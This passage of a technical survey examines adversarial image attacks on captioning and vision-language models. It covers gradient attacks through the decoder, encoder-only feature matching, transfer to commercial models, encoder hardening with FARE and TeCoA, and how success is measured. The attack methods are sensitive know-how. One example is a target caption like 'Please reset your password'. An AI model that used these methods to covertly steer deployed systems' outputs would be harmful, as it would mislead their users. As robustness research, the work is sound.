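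They reported success by position only for Show-and-Tell, so we can't tell whether success declined more gently in the captioners with a direct route. Some of the failures on Show-Attend-and-Tell also came at the end of the caption. In the supplement to their paper, Xu and colleagues showed a target ending "with a blue sky in the background", but the captioner stopped after "sky". For another target, it wrote the whole caption and then added "and a cord". They attributed both failures to the loose connection between such phrases and the rest of a sentence, an explanation that doesn't involve recurrent Jacobians.

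### Late words or accumulated errors?

The success rate can fall with position even if the image influences late words as much as early ones. Suppose each target word has a 95% chance of appearing if all the words before it are right, and one wrong word makes all later words wrong. The first word is then right 95% of the time, but the tenth is right only about 60% of the time.

This simple model fits the complete-caption results surprisingly well. With ten words and a stop word, a constant rate of 92.8% per position gives the EM attack's 44.0% success on Show-and-Tell with Inception-v3. The model also predicts that 65.7% of the target's words will appear in the right place on average, close to the 66.4% that Xu and colleagues measured. For ResNet-101, the prediction is 58.5% and the measured value is 59.4%. This is only rough evidence, since captions vary in length and nearly all start with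 "a", but these averages would look much the same if late words were no harder than early ones.

By the same arithmetic, a success rate of 99.3% on whole captions corresponds to about 99.9% at each word position. Show-Attend-and-Tell and Show-and-Tell therefore differ by only seven points per position, which grows to 55 points over a complete caption.

The experiment with one observed word gives better evidence that later words are harder to control, because success still fell with position even though there were no earlier target words to get wrong apart from the opening "a". But two other things also change with position. A later observed word has more latent words before it, all of which the attack must account for. The kind of word changes too. In Tanti and colleagues' nine-word captions, the second word was usually a noun, while the third was a preposition or a verb about two thirds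 of the time, and the image had less influence on such words. An even better test would feed the decoder the target's own prefix, attack one position at a time, and compare the perturbation sizes needed.

SCST is another problem for the explanation. With one observed word, the EM attack's success rate on SCST is almost exactly midway between its rates on the other two captioners with the same encoder. SCST and Show-Attend-and-Tell both have a direct route, so the presence of one can't explain the difference between them.

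### Settings and checkpoints

For a complete caption, the EM attack has no blanks to fill, so it minimises the same two terms as the log-probability attack by Chen and colleagues. Xu and colleagues multiplied the size penalty by a fixed constant, $\lambda = 0.1$, instead of searching for a constant $c$ that worked. After adjusting for the different pixel scales, this is like fixing $c$ at 40.

A fixed $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attack penalizes the size of the perturbation. Once the attack has settled, enlarging the perturbation a little would lower the loss by only as much as it would raise the penalty. If a captioner's late words respond weakly to the image, the attack reaches that balance at a smaller perturbation and leaves some words unchanged that a larger one could have changed. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 lowered the EM attack's success from 99.3%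 to 41.3%, about as low as on Show-and-Tell, and reduced the average perturbation size from 4.28 to 0.75.

However, differences in the amount of noise can't explain the whole gap. For complete captions, perturbations on Show-and-Tell averaged 4.60 in size with Inception-v3 and 4.97 with ResNet-101, so the attack used slightly more noise than on Show-Attend-and-Tell and still failed more often. The explanation fits better for single observed words, where the average was 2.26 on Show-and-Tell with Inception-v3 and 3.03 on Show-Attend-and-Tell.

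Results also depend on the checkpoint, the set of trained weights under attack. When Xu and colleagues repeated the EM attack with code based on Show-and-Fool, on what was apparently Chen and colleagues' checkpoint, success on complete captions rose from 44.0% to 71.3%. They had set $\lambda$ to 1 for this test, which penalizes noise more heavily. Two copies of the same design, attacked with different software, differed by 27 points, about half the gap between the two designs.

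Even 71.3% is well short of the 95.4% that Chen and colleagues achieved with the log-probability loss and a search over $c$. Their margin loss also did worse when Xu and colleagues repeated the attack, succeeding 65.9% of the time instead of 95.8%. Xu and colleagues used a fixed penalty on noise and set the required margin to 10,000, the default in the released code, where Chen and colleagues used 1. Logits never differ by nearly that much, so the attack would have kept optimizing words that already had the highest logit.

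Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, even got the opposite ranking. They started every attack from the same photograph of a tray of food. Show-and-Fool succeeded on Show-and-Tell 95.1% of the time, while the EM and SVM attacks succeeded on Show-Attend-and-Tell 77.1% and 82.1% of the time. Show-and-Fool's perturbations were also only a quarter to a third as large per pixel. But it took 178 seconds per image, compared with about 20 for the other two, so the comparison is weak evidence about which captioner is harder to attack. It does confirm that an attacker who spends more time can control whole captions in Show-and-Tell, including the late words.

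Chen and colleagues suggested that attention and the choice of encoder and decoder make little difference to robustness, because images that fooled Show-and-Tell also changed the captions of Show-Attend-and-Tell. This is evidence that the two models share a weakness, but it doesn't measure how hard each one is to attack directly.

### An attack without the decoder's gradient

If long chains of Jacobians cause the gap, it should shrink for an attack that doesn't use them. One such attack, by Aafaq and colleagues, makes the encoder's features for one image resemble those for a target image, without differentiating through the decoder. The table shows how often the captioner then gave both images exactly the same caption, at four settings of the scale that limits the perturbation.

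| Perturbation scale | Show-and-Tell: exact matches | Show-and-Tell: mean $L_2$ size | Show-Attend-and-Tell: exact matches | Show-Attend-and-Tell: mean $L_2$ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31.9% | 1.76 | 39.3% | 4.53 |
| 0.1 | 47.7% | 2.95 | 49.7% | 4.44 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 4.84 | 57.2% | 5.84 |
| 0.3 | 64.1% | 6.56 | 66.7% | 10.65 |

The gap is 2.6 points at the largest scale and never more than 7.4. (The paper's text gives the range from 39.3% to 66.7% for Show-and-Tell, but its tables list those figures under Show-Attend-and-Tell.) Successful perturbations were also larger on average for Show-Attend-and-Tell, so by that measure it was slightly harder to attack than Show-and-Tell.

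Aafaq and colleagues drew the expected conclusion that the long route through Show-and-Tell's decoder hurts Xu and colleagues' attack but not their own. There is good reason to think that an attack can, in principle, still control late words. If the encoder's features for the perturbed image exactly matched those for the target image, either captioner would write the whole target caption, because that is what it writes for the target image. Weak gradients would then make the right features hard to find, but the decoder would still respond to them.

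The comparison has limits, though. Aafaq and colleagues' attack did better than Xu and colleagues' EM attack on Show-and-Tell but much worse on Show-Attend-and-Tell, with 66.7% against 99.3%. Most of the narrowing of the gap between the two captioners therefore came from worse results on the easier one, and an attack with a bottleneck in the encoder would produce that pattern whatever the decoder was like. The targets also differed, because Xu and colleagues chose sentences and Aafaq and colleagues chose images.

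Chaturvedi and Garain's main attack also works on the encoder alone, and neither captioner was consistently easier to attack. Starting from a black image with no limit on noise, the attack reproduced the target image's caption 74.0% of the time on Show-and-Tell and 81.0% on Show-Attend-and-Tell. Starting from the tray of food and keeping the changes small, it did so 56.9% and 50.3% of the time. Neither study found a gap close to 55 points, and the small gaps here could easily come from the captioners' different encoders, Inception-v3 and VGG16.

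### Noise gathers where attention falls

Attention affects both where the attacker's changes go and how well they work. In their supplement, Xu and colleagues observed that the noise was concentrated in certain areas of the image for Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, but covered the whole image for Show-and-Tell with Inception-v3. They also plotted the attention at each word for two images, and most of the attended points lay inside the noisy areas.

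The formula for the context vector explains why. With the previous state held fixed, the effect of region $i$ on the context vector at position $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial a_i} = \alpha_{ti}\left[\,I + (a_i - v_t)\left(\frac{\partial s_{ti}}{\partial a_i}\right)^{\!\top}\right]$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $s_{ti}$ is the score that the attention softmax turns into the weight $\alpha_{ti}$. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the region's features, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention the region receives. The attention weight multiplies both. A region with a weight near zero therefore has almost no influence on that word by this route, and a small change to it won't attract much attention either.

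Because of the size penalty, the perturbation equals $-\nabla_x L / 2\lambda$ once the attack has converged, except at pixels at the ends of their range. The noise map therefore shows the remaining gradient. It won't match the attention map exactly, because the regions also affect the word through the attention at earlier words and through the LSTM's initial state, which depends on the average of all the features. Xu and colleagues made the same point about earlier words and left the exact relationship to future research. The perturbation may also have drawn the attention to those areas, and two examples can't show which came first.

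### One perturbation for every word

Attention may also make a captioner easier to attack, because the one perturbation that has to produce every target word can change different regions for different words. In Chaturvedi and Garain's copy of Show-and-Tell, the gradients of all the words pass through a single vector of 2,048 features. Their copy of Show-Attend-and-Tell has 196 regions with 512 features each, so two words that attend to different regions can depend on largely different pixels.

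When words depend on the same pixels, their gradients may conflict. Suppose the gradient of an early word's log-probability has length 1, a late word's has length 0.13, and the two point 120 degrees apart. A step along their sum raises the early word's log-probability by 0.935 times the step's scale but lowers the late word's by 0.048 times that scale, even though the sum includes the late word's gradient. If both gradients had length 1 at the same angle, a step along their sum would raise both log-probabilities by 0.5 times its scale. A conflict that would only slow the attack when the image affects both words equally can therefore prevent it from producing the late word when the image affects that word only weakly.

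The margin loss helps here because once the early word reaches its margin, the attack works only on the late word, until this pushes the early word back below its margin. The early word never reaches a required margin of 10,000, which may be one reason the loss helped Xu and colleagues less than it helped Chen and colleagues.

Even when the gradients for different words conflict, some direction will almost always raise all the target words at once, at least for small steps, because there are only eleven positions and 2,048 features. But raising them all may require more noise. If two words' gradients have the same length, raising both words by a given amount takes a step 1.4 times as long as raising one by that amount when the gradients are perpendicular, and twice as long when they are 120 degrees apart.

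There is little direct evidence of such conflicts. Arokiaraj and colleagues reported that their attack on Qwen2.5-VL made "A", the first word of their target, less probable, by an average of 0.25 to 0.33 depending on the attack's outcome. They argued that a loss averaged over the target's tokens can fall even when one of them becomes less probable, which is certainly possible. But these figures come from the same analysis as the implausible rank of 3,488 for every image, so they are weak evidence.

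## Can the attacker avoid the language model by attacking only the image encoder?

A captioner's decoder receives only the features that the encoder computes from the image, so an attacker who can control those features doesn't need a gradient through the decoder. The calculation then doesn't involve the dependence between words. In an early test of this idea, ordinary attacks on a classifier rarely put the intended words into the caption, and the researchers took this as proof that captioners are harder to fool.

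### Fooling the classifier inside the captioner

Chen and colleagues selected 800 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3, the type of network in their captioner's encoder, classified correctly. They used two standard attacks to make Inception-v3 give each photograph a randomly chosen wrong label, and both succeeded on every image. Show-and-Tell then captioned the same perturbed images. The target label or a related word appeared in only 22.4% of the captions after the Carlini-Wagner attack and 34.5% after the iterative fast gradient sign method, which repeats the single-step attack from the first section many times.

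The criterion was loose because Chen and colleagues accepted words from up to five levels of broader categories. If the target was "broccoli", "vegetable" and "food" also counted. The perturbations were also larger than Show-and-Fool's, with average $L_2$ sizes of 2.870 and 15.596, compared with 2.213 for complete captions.

The attacks mostly failed because the decoder takes the image encoder's features as input, not the classifier's label. Inception-v3's last hidden layer has 2,048 features, and the classifier multiplies them by a matrix to get about 1,000 logits. The features can therefore change in more than 1,000 independent directions without affecting the logits, but those changes can still affect the decoder's output.

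The attack can also succeed without making the features resemble those of real broccoli. Suppose an encoder has two features, $a$ and $b$, both 0 for a photograph of a dog and both 4 for a photograph of broccoli. The classifier outputs "broccoli" when $a > 1$, and the decoder writes "broccoli" when $a + b > 4$. An attack on the dog photograph that raises $a$ to 1.5 and leaves $b$ at 0 changes the label but not the caption.

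Chen and colleagues mention that their captioners' encoders were fine-tuned during training on captions. If the attacks targeted the original classifier, the perturbations also had to transfer to a network with different weights, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the failures.

The test therefore measures how well an attack on one output carries over to another that it did not optimise. The reverse test would check whether Show-and-Fool's images change the classifier's label. If the label usually stayed the same, that would not show that classifiers are hard to fool. Poor transfer to captions likewise does not show that captioning models are hard to fool, and Chen and colleagues nearly always succeeded when they attacked the caption directly.

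Aafaq and colleagues gave the same explanation, writing that a classifier attack can't be expected to work well on a decoder that reads hidden features. But they also said the two low percentages confirmed that captioners are inherently harder to attack.

### Copying another picture's features

The obvious remedy is to attack the hidden layer. In feature matching, the attacker chooses a target image $y$ and minimises

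$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(y)\|_2^2$$

where $\phi$ computes the features that the decoder reads. The loss contains no words, so the attacker has no prefix to choose and no argmax to get around. The gradient passes through the encoder alone, as it would in an attack on a classifier.

The features don't have to match perfectly for the captions to match. Let $m$ be the smallest gap between the two highest logits at any position in the caption that greedy decoding produces for $y$. If the remaining difference in features changes every logit by less than $m/2$, given the preceding words of that caption, each of its words still ranks first. By the same induction as for teacher forcing, greedy decoding then produces the same caption for the perturbed image. Near-ties, such as between "road" and "street", make $m$ small, so an attack can reproduce the caption's meaning but not its exact wording.

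Aafaq and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they were the first to attack a captioner through its encoder alone, but Chaturvedi and Garain had done so in 2019. The 2021 attack differs in using a generator, a network that turns a fixed random pattern into a perturbation. Aafaq and colleagues scale the generator's output, add it to the source image and pass the result through a pretrained CNN cut off at the chosen layer. The gradient of the squared distance to the target's features improves the perturbed image, and the generator then learns to produce the improved perturbation. (As printed, the generator's loss takes the logarithm of pixel changes, which can be negative, so the program must have rescaled them or used a different loss.)

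They describe this as a generative adversarial network with the CNN as its discriminator. The discriminator in such a network ordinarily learns to tell real images from generated ones, but here the CNN only supplies features to compare. They trained the generator for 300 epochs on images from one source class at a time.

In their comparison with Chen and colleagues' classifier attacks, they give feature matching's exact-caption rate on Show-and-Tell as 66.7%, but that is the rate for Show-Attend-and-Tell. The correct rate for Show-and-Tell is 64.1%.

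The slip hardly affects the comparison. With perturbations of almost the same size, feature matching produced the exact caption 47.7% of the time, while the Carlini-Wagner attack produced even a related word only 22.4% of the time. The two groups used different images and targets, but feature matching did better despite being judged by a much stricter criterion. Attacking the hidden layer instead of the label evidently removes much of the difficulty that Chen and colleagues measured.

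Making the decoder larger did not help against this attack. Aafaq and colleagues trained two plain captioners that differed only in the size of the LSTM's hidden state. At the largest perturbation scale, the CIDEr score fell from 77.0 to 10.1 with 512 units and from 67.9 to 8.6 with 2,048.

### Which features to attack

Most newer encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and output one vector, called a patch token, for each. They also output a class token that summarises the whole image. In a typical vision-language model, a small connector converts the patch tokens into a form that the language model can process alongside the text prompt.

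*I See Dead People* (Lapid and Sipper, 2023) attacks ViT-GPT2, a captioner with a vision transformer encoder and the language model GPT-2 as its decoder. The attacks use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. The targeted attack makes the altered image's features more similar to those of a target image, and the untargeted attack makes them less similar to those of the original image.

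An untargeted attack on the image features is less likely to only replace a word with a synonym than an attack that lowers the original caption's probability, because the whole caption depends on the features.

Lapid and Sipper measured the effect with CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give similar vectors to images and texts that belong together. With changes limited to 0.05 of the pixel range, the untargeted attack lowered the average similarity between image and caption from 0.273 to 0.166. Their other figures are hard to interpret. The average for unattacked images ranges from 0.261 to 0.364 across their eight settings, although averages over 1,000 randomly chosen images should differ by only a few thousandths. They also scored the targeted attack by how poorly the caption fitted the original image, which doesn't measure whether the caption matched the target.

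They then submitted perturbed images to a copy of the captioner hosted by Hugging Face, and it produced the same captions as their own copy. The attack required only the encoder's weights, which anyone can download.

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces VT-Attack, an untargeted attack on larger vision-language models. The attack has three losses. The first moves each patch token away from its original value. The second moves each patch token away from the centre of its original cluster, since tokens from the same object tend to lie close together. The third makes the class token less similar to CLIP's vector for the image's caption. On LLaVA, a widely used open model, the first loss alone lowered the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) from 31.94 to 20.83. All three together lowered it only slightly further, to 20.33.

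In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) simplified the attack further by lowering only the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed patch tokens. They reasoned that language models usually read the patch tokens, so an attack on the class token affects the model's input only indirectly. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with a perturbation limit of 4/255, attacking the class token lowered the CIDEr score on MSCOCO from 115.5 to 25.5, while attacking the patch tokens lowered it to 7.1. Attacking both lowered it to 10.5, so including the class token made the attack weaker.

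The measure of distance mattered even more. When Mei and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, the score fell only to 39.6. They suggested that an attack using Euclidean distance can put most of the change into a few dimensions that hardly affect the connector's output.

They also proved that the change reaches the language model's input if the connector is linear. For a connector with matrix $W_a$,

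$$\|\Delta z_m\|_F \geq \sigma_{\min}(W_a)\,\|\Delta z_v\|_F$$

where $\Delta z_v$ is the change in the patch tokens, $\Delta z_m$ is the change in the language model's input, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the matrix can shrink a vector. The result is weaker than it may seem. The factor can be very small, and a changed input doesn't guarantee different words. LLaVA-1.5 also has a two-layer, nonlinear connector, so the proof doesn't cover the version they attacked. The experiments are better evidence than the bound.

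Largely the same group refined the attack in a second paper, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*. Moving features away from the original leaves the direction open, and they found that the search tended to concentrate on a few tokens. PA-Attack therefore adds a destination. It groups the features of 3,000 other photographs into 20 clusters, averages each cluster and moves the image towards the average that resembles it least. It also gives more weight to patches that receive more attention from the class token, and recalculates these weights after 50 of its 150 steps. (The final printed formula has an extra minus sign that would reverse both goals.)

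The table compares the attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B by the CIDEr score they left on MSCOCO.

| Attack | Features attacked | Steps | CIDEr at 2/255 | CIDEr at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| Class token only | Class token | 100 | 43.6 | 25.5 |
| VT-Attack | Patch tokens, clusters and class token | 1,000 | 50.8 | 12.2 |
| VEAttack | Patch tokens | 100 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| PA-Attack | Patch tokens, weighted by attention | 150 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

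The simpler attack already lowers captioning scores so much that PA-Attack has little room to improve on it. When Mei and colleagues gave both attacks 150 steps, the simpler one reduced the captioning score by 94.8% and PA-Attack reduced it by 96.5%. The difference was larger on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, where the simpler attack reduced the score by 77.9% and PA-Attack by 86.3%. Averaged over three models and five tests, PA-Attack lowered scores by 75.1% at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

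### Time and memory

An encoder-only attack saves the most memory and time when the language model is large. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models whose encoders contained between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On two of them, leaving the language model out of the gradient calculation reduced memory use from 44–47% to 13–16% of an 80-gigabyte processor's memory. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding.

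Those times come from a single setup, and other attackers have used the full gradient without such trouble. In a broader comparison by Mei and colleagues on the whole MSCOCO test set, Schlarmann and Hein's white-box attack needed an estimated 41.9 hours and VEAttack took 5.3. Their claim of an eightfold speedup comes from these figures, but that VEAttack run used 50 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. With 100 steps and a limit of 4/255, VEAttack took 8.5 hours, about five times faster than the white-box attack.

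The white-box attack was still more damaging. It reduced the CIDEr score to 3.1, compared with 7.1 for VEAttack at 4/255, and TextVQA accuracy to zero, compared with 10.1%. The decoder's gradient indicates which feature changes matter most, and an attacker who uses only the encoder doesn't have that information.

In return, one perturbed image works for many prompts, because the encoder's features in these models don't depend on the prompt, unlike the loss in a white-box attack through the whole model. Wang and colleagues tested this on the model Otter with ten prompts for each of three tasks. An attack through the whole model made 81.2% of the captions wrong but only 13.7% of the answers to general questions, such as whether the image shows a pen. That is close to the 11.4% of answers that tiny random noise made wrong. VT-Attack, which attacks only the encoder, made 91.4% of the captions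 and 71.5% of the answers wrong.

### A picture instead of a sentence

The main drawback of feature matching is that the attacker has to specify the target as a picture. To get a particular sentence, the attacker needs a picture that the model already describes in those words. Chen and colleagues took all their targets from such pictures, but an attacker who wants a sentence like "Please reset your password" has no such picture to use.

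The attacker also loses control over individual words and their positions. A picture of a man on a horse may lead to "A man riding a horse" or "A person on a brown horse", and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. The attacker can't specify a partial caption with "riding" as its third word, and can't target a list of keywords without a scene that contains them. Controlling these details requires including the decoder in the attack and dealing with the dependence between its words.

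Even getting the right content can be difficult. Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target images and minimised the squared distance between each pair's features. They then asked another language model whether the resulting description matched the target's.

| Model | Targeted success at 0.05 | Targeted success at 0.20 | Untargeted success at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
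| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The limits are fractions of the pixel range, so even 0.05 allows about three times as much change as 4/255. The untargeted attack can move the features anywhere that changes the description, while the targeted attack has to move them into one particular region.

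Zini and colleagues concluded that Phi-3.5-Vision is highly robust to targeted attacks, but a weak search could also explain their result. They ran only 50 steps, and quadrupling the perturbation limit didn't raise the success rate on that model, even though the higher limit allows every perturbation the lower one does. Zhang and colleagues' feature matching on Qwen3-VL had a complete replacement rate of 38% at a limit of 4/255. The models and criteria differ, but the gap suggests that Zini and colleagues' rates underestimate what feature matching can do.

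In a related attack, described in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) made adversarial images using the text "a photo of" followed by a class name, aimed at the main object. LLaVA's general descriptions became completely wrong, but it still answered most questions about other parts of the image correctly. The attack targeted only a short label, which contains nothing about the background. Matching all the patch tokens of a target picture should replace more of the scene, because those tokens encode the background too.

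### When the attacker cannot see the encoder

Commercial models don't give outsiders access to their encoders. An attacker can instead use several public encoders as stand-ins, called surrogates, and hope that a perturbation that works on all of them also works on the hidden one. In the notation of Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{sim}\left(E_i(x+\delta),\, E_i(y)\right)$$

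where $E_1, \dots, E_M$ are the surrogates and sim measures how similar two sets of features are. The approach relies on different encoders learning partly the same features. Using several surrogates discourages perturbations that exploit a peculiarity of one network.

Gradients can also conflict when attacking only the image encoder, as they can for the words of a caption. *M-Attack*, an earlier method, compares random crops of the images as well as whole images. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that the gradients from different crops are almost perpendicular, partly because a vision transformer's gradient changes sharply when the image shifts. The paper's improved method reduces this noise in the gradient.

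Shahgir and colleagues trained a generator to provide a starting point for such attacks. It accepts any source and target image, whereas Aafaq and colleagues had to train a generator for each source class. An existing attack that used five surrogates and started from the generator's output succeeded 76.2% of the time on average across six open models. It succeeded on 36.8% of image pairs with GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% with Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% with Claude Opus 5.5. Without the generator, the average success rate was 3.7 percentage points lower on the open models and 4.4 points lower on the commercial ones.

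These rates depend heavily on the size of the perturbation. With three surrogates and a random start, the same attack succeeded on 61.6% of image pairs for the open models at a limit of 16/255, but on only 22.5% at 8/255. The rates also depend on the type of photograph. On images from ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects, the success rate with GPT-6.1 Sol dropped to 17.3% even with the generator.

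An attacker without access to logits can still read the model's answers. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used these answers to improve an attack that began with surrogate models. They turned a target text into a picture with an image generator, then altered the input image so that its features matched the picture's. Next, they queried the victim model with random variations of the altered image and measured how similar each answer was to the target text. Changes that bring the answers closer to the target show which way to move the image, much as a gradient would.

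This feedback scores the answer as a whole, so the attacker doesn't have to model how one word affects the next. But it is less informative than logits, because under greedy decoding a small change to the image often leaves the answer unchanged, and the similarity score then doesn't show whether the change helped. The random alterations therefore have to be large enough to change some words, and each one requires a query.

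Turning the text into a picture also lets the attacker start from a sentence again, which recovers part of what feature matching gives up. But the picture contains details that are not in the sentence. *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generated "photo of a dog", which has to show a particular breed and background. Huang, Luo and colleagues used surrogate models to compute one gradient for matching the generated picture and another for matching the text. The two gradients opposed each other for 15.5% of 200 images at the first step and for 83.5% by step 299.

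Their remedy changes the picture's gradient $g_I$ only when it opposes the text's gradient $g_T$. In that case, they remove the opposing part:

$$g_\perp = g_I - \frac{\langle g_I, g_T\rangle}{\|g_T\|_2^2}\, g_T$$

The remaining component is perpendicular to the text's gradient, so to first order it no longer works against the text. The method adds the two gradients with fixed weights. It succeeded in 96% of attempts on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The text moves the image towards a meaning but still doesn't determine the wording of the answer.

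### Hardening the encoder

Pixel changes can affect the text only through the encoder. If small perturbations could not move the features far, they would barely change the language model's input, whether or not the attacker used the decoder's gradient. Many models also share the same few encoders, especially CLIP's, so defenders can train one encoder and use it in several models.

The usual method is adversarial training, which alternates between attacking the encoder and adjusting its weights to resist the attack. *Robust CLIP* proposed a version called FARE, which minimises

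$$\mathbb{E}_x \left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi_\theta$ is the one being trained. The new encoder learns to produce the same features for a perturbed image as the original encoder produces for the clean image, so a language model trained with the original encoder can use the new one without retraining. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to classify perturbed images correctly by matching them to the text of their labels.

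Mei and colleagues tested both with VEAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255, twice that used to train the encoders. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's CIDEr score with each of the three encoders, for perturbations computed on each of them.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | Attack computed on ordinary CLIP | Attack computed on TeCoA | Attack computed on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 38.7 |
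| TeCoA | 88.3 | 92.2 | 25.3 | 54.5 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 25.1 | 48.6 |

Hardening the encoder almost completely blocked perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP. TeCoA's score was slightly higher under these attacks than on clean images, probably because the attacks used a sample of 500 images and the clean scores did not. Hardening was much less effective against an attacker who knew about it, and it lowered the score on clean images by 11% with FARE and 24% with TeCoA.

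The two hardened encoders, FARE and TeCoA, did equally well against perturbations computed on TeCoA, which lowered FARE's score to 25.1. Attacking FARE directly left its score at 48.6, which makes it look about twice as robust as TeCoA. But an attacker who knows FARE's weights could also use the TeCoA perturbations, so the direct attack had not found the worst case.

One reason for the remaining weakness may be that FARE trains the encoder to keep the class token stable, while LLaVA uses the patch tokens. The class token summarizes the whole image, so keeping it stable protects the patch tokens only indirectly.

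A hardened encoder can also help attackers, because it makes a better surrogate. With a limit of 16/255, perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP lowered the captioning score of MiniGPT-4, which has a different encoder, from 96.7 to 55.2, while those computed on FARE, a hardened encoder, lowered it to 8.9. Mei and colleagues explained that a hardened encoder resists fine noise specific to one network, so the attacker has to change features that other encoders also use. Transfer remained limited for some models, such as Qwen-VL, whose score fell from 138.5 to 131.2 with the CLIP perturbations and to 101.4 with the FARE ones.

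Three 2026 papers try to improve this training. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* still hardens CLIP once and places it in LLaVA, then tests the result on classification, captioning and question answering. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* uses richer text descriptions to create the training attacks, so the attacks depend less on the exact wording of a label. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* criticises the common practice of hardening CLIP on a classification dataset. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and switching to class labels weakens the encoder's other abilities and limits how well its robustness carries over to new tasks.

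Resistance to adversarial noise doesn't necessarily make an encoder more reliable in other ways. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on difficult natural variation in classification, segmentation and question answering. In most cases, robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP.

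## How does one decide that an attack on a caption has succeeded?

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the model outputs the target label. Success is less clear for captions, because a caption can differ from the target by one word and be false, or share almost no phrases with it and still describe the same scene. Researchers have used at least six criteria for success, and the success rate can depend more on the criterion than on the attack.

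The strictest test is exact match, which Chen and colleagues used for complete captions. Xu and colleagues also required the exact words at the prescribed positions, but they reported two measures of partial matches too. Precision is the share of correct words among the target positions that the output reaches, and recall is the share among all target positions. One extra word near the beginning can sharply lower both by shifting the later words out of position. A keyword test checks only whether certain words appear anywhere in the caption.

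BLEU and METEOR come from machine translation. For a target of $N$ words and an output of $M$ words, BLEU-$n$ is

$$\min\left(1, e^{1-N/M}\right) \cdot \left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the output's $k$-word phrases that also occur in the target. The first factor lowers the score of short outputs. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms. In its original form, the score is

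$$\frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{g}{m}\right)^{3}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of matched words, $P$ and $R$ are their shares of the output and the target, and $g$ is the number of unbroken runs they form. Recall counts for more than precision, and scattered matches lower the score.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how much these measures can disagree. They perturbed a photograph of a desk until Show-and-Tell produced the target caption, "A cat laying in a sink in a bathroom". Show-Attend-and-Tell captioned the same perturbed image "A cat is sitting in a bathroom sink", a near paraphrase of the target. The table compares that near paraphrase with two other captions: the target with "dog" in place of "cat", and the unrelated "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard".

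| Yardstick | Near-paraphrase | One wrong word | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | fails | fails | fails |
| Recall by position | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Contains "cat", "sink" and "bathroom" | yes | no | no |
| BLEU-1 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| METEOR, original formula | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

Only the keyword test ranks the paraphrase above the sentence about the wrong animal. BLEU-4 gives the paraphrase the same score as the sentence about the surfer, because neither shares a four-word phrase with the target. The surfer sentence's other scores come entirely from matching the word "a".

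### The same images, counted four ways

Aafaq and colleagues argued that exact match is an inappropriate criterion because two completely different captions can both be correct. They also counted an attack as successful if the METEOR score between the output and the target exceeded a threshold. On Show-and-Tell at their smallest perturbation scale, 31.9% of the captions matched exactly, 50.4% scored above 0.25, 64.1% above 0.20 and 71.3% above 0.15. They then searched the remaining failures for keywords and found at least one in 93.7% of them. If that share holds for Show-and-Tell, a one-keyword criterion would raise the success rate on the same images to about 98%.

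A threshold of 0.15 is low. The surfer caption would pass it under the original formula, although later versions of METEOR give less weight to words like "a". In Chen and colleagues' strongest transfer test, the captions of perturbed images averaged a METEOR score of 0.110 against those of the unaltered images, even though most presumably described something else, so some unrelated pairs must score above 0.15 by chance.

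Partial credit therefore needs a baseline. The results of Xu and colleagues contain one, although they did not present it as a baseline. When they penalised the size of the perturbation so heavily that only 1.2% of attacks on Show-Attend-and-Tell succeeded, precision was still 0.21. Captions tend to begin with "A" and have similar structures, so a precision of about 0.2 means that the attack has achieved almost nothing.

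### 95.8% or 65.9%?

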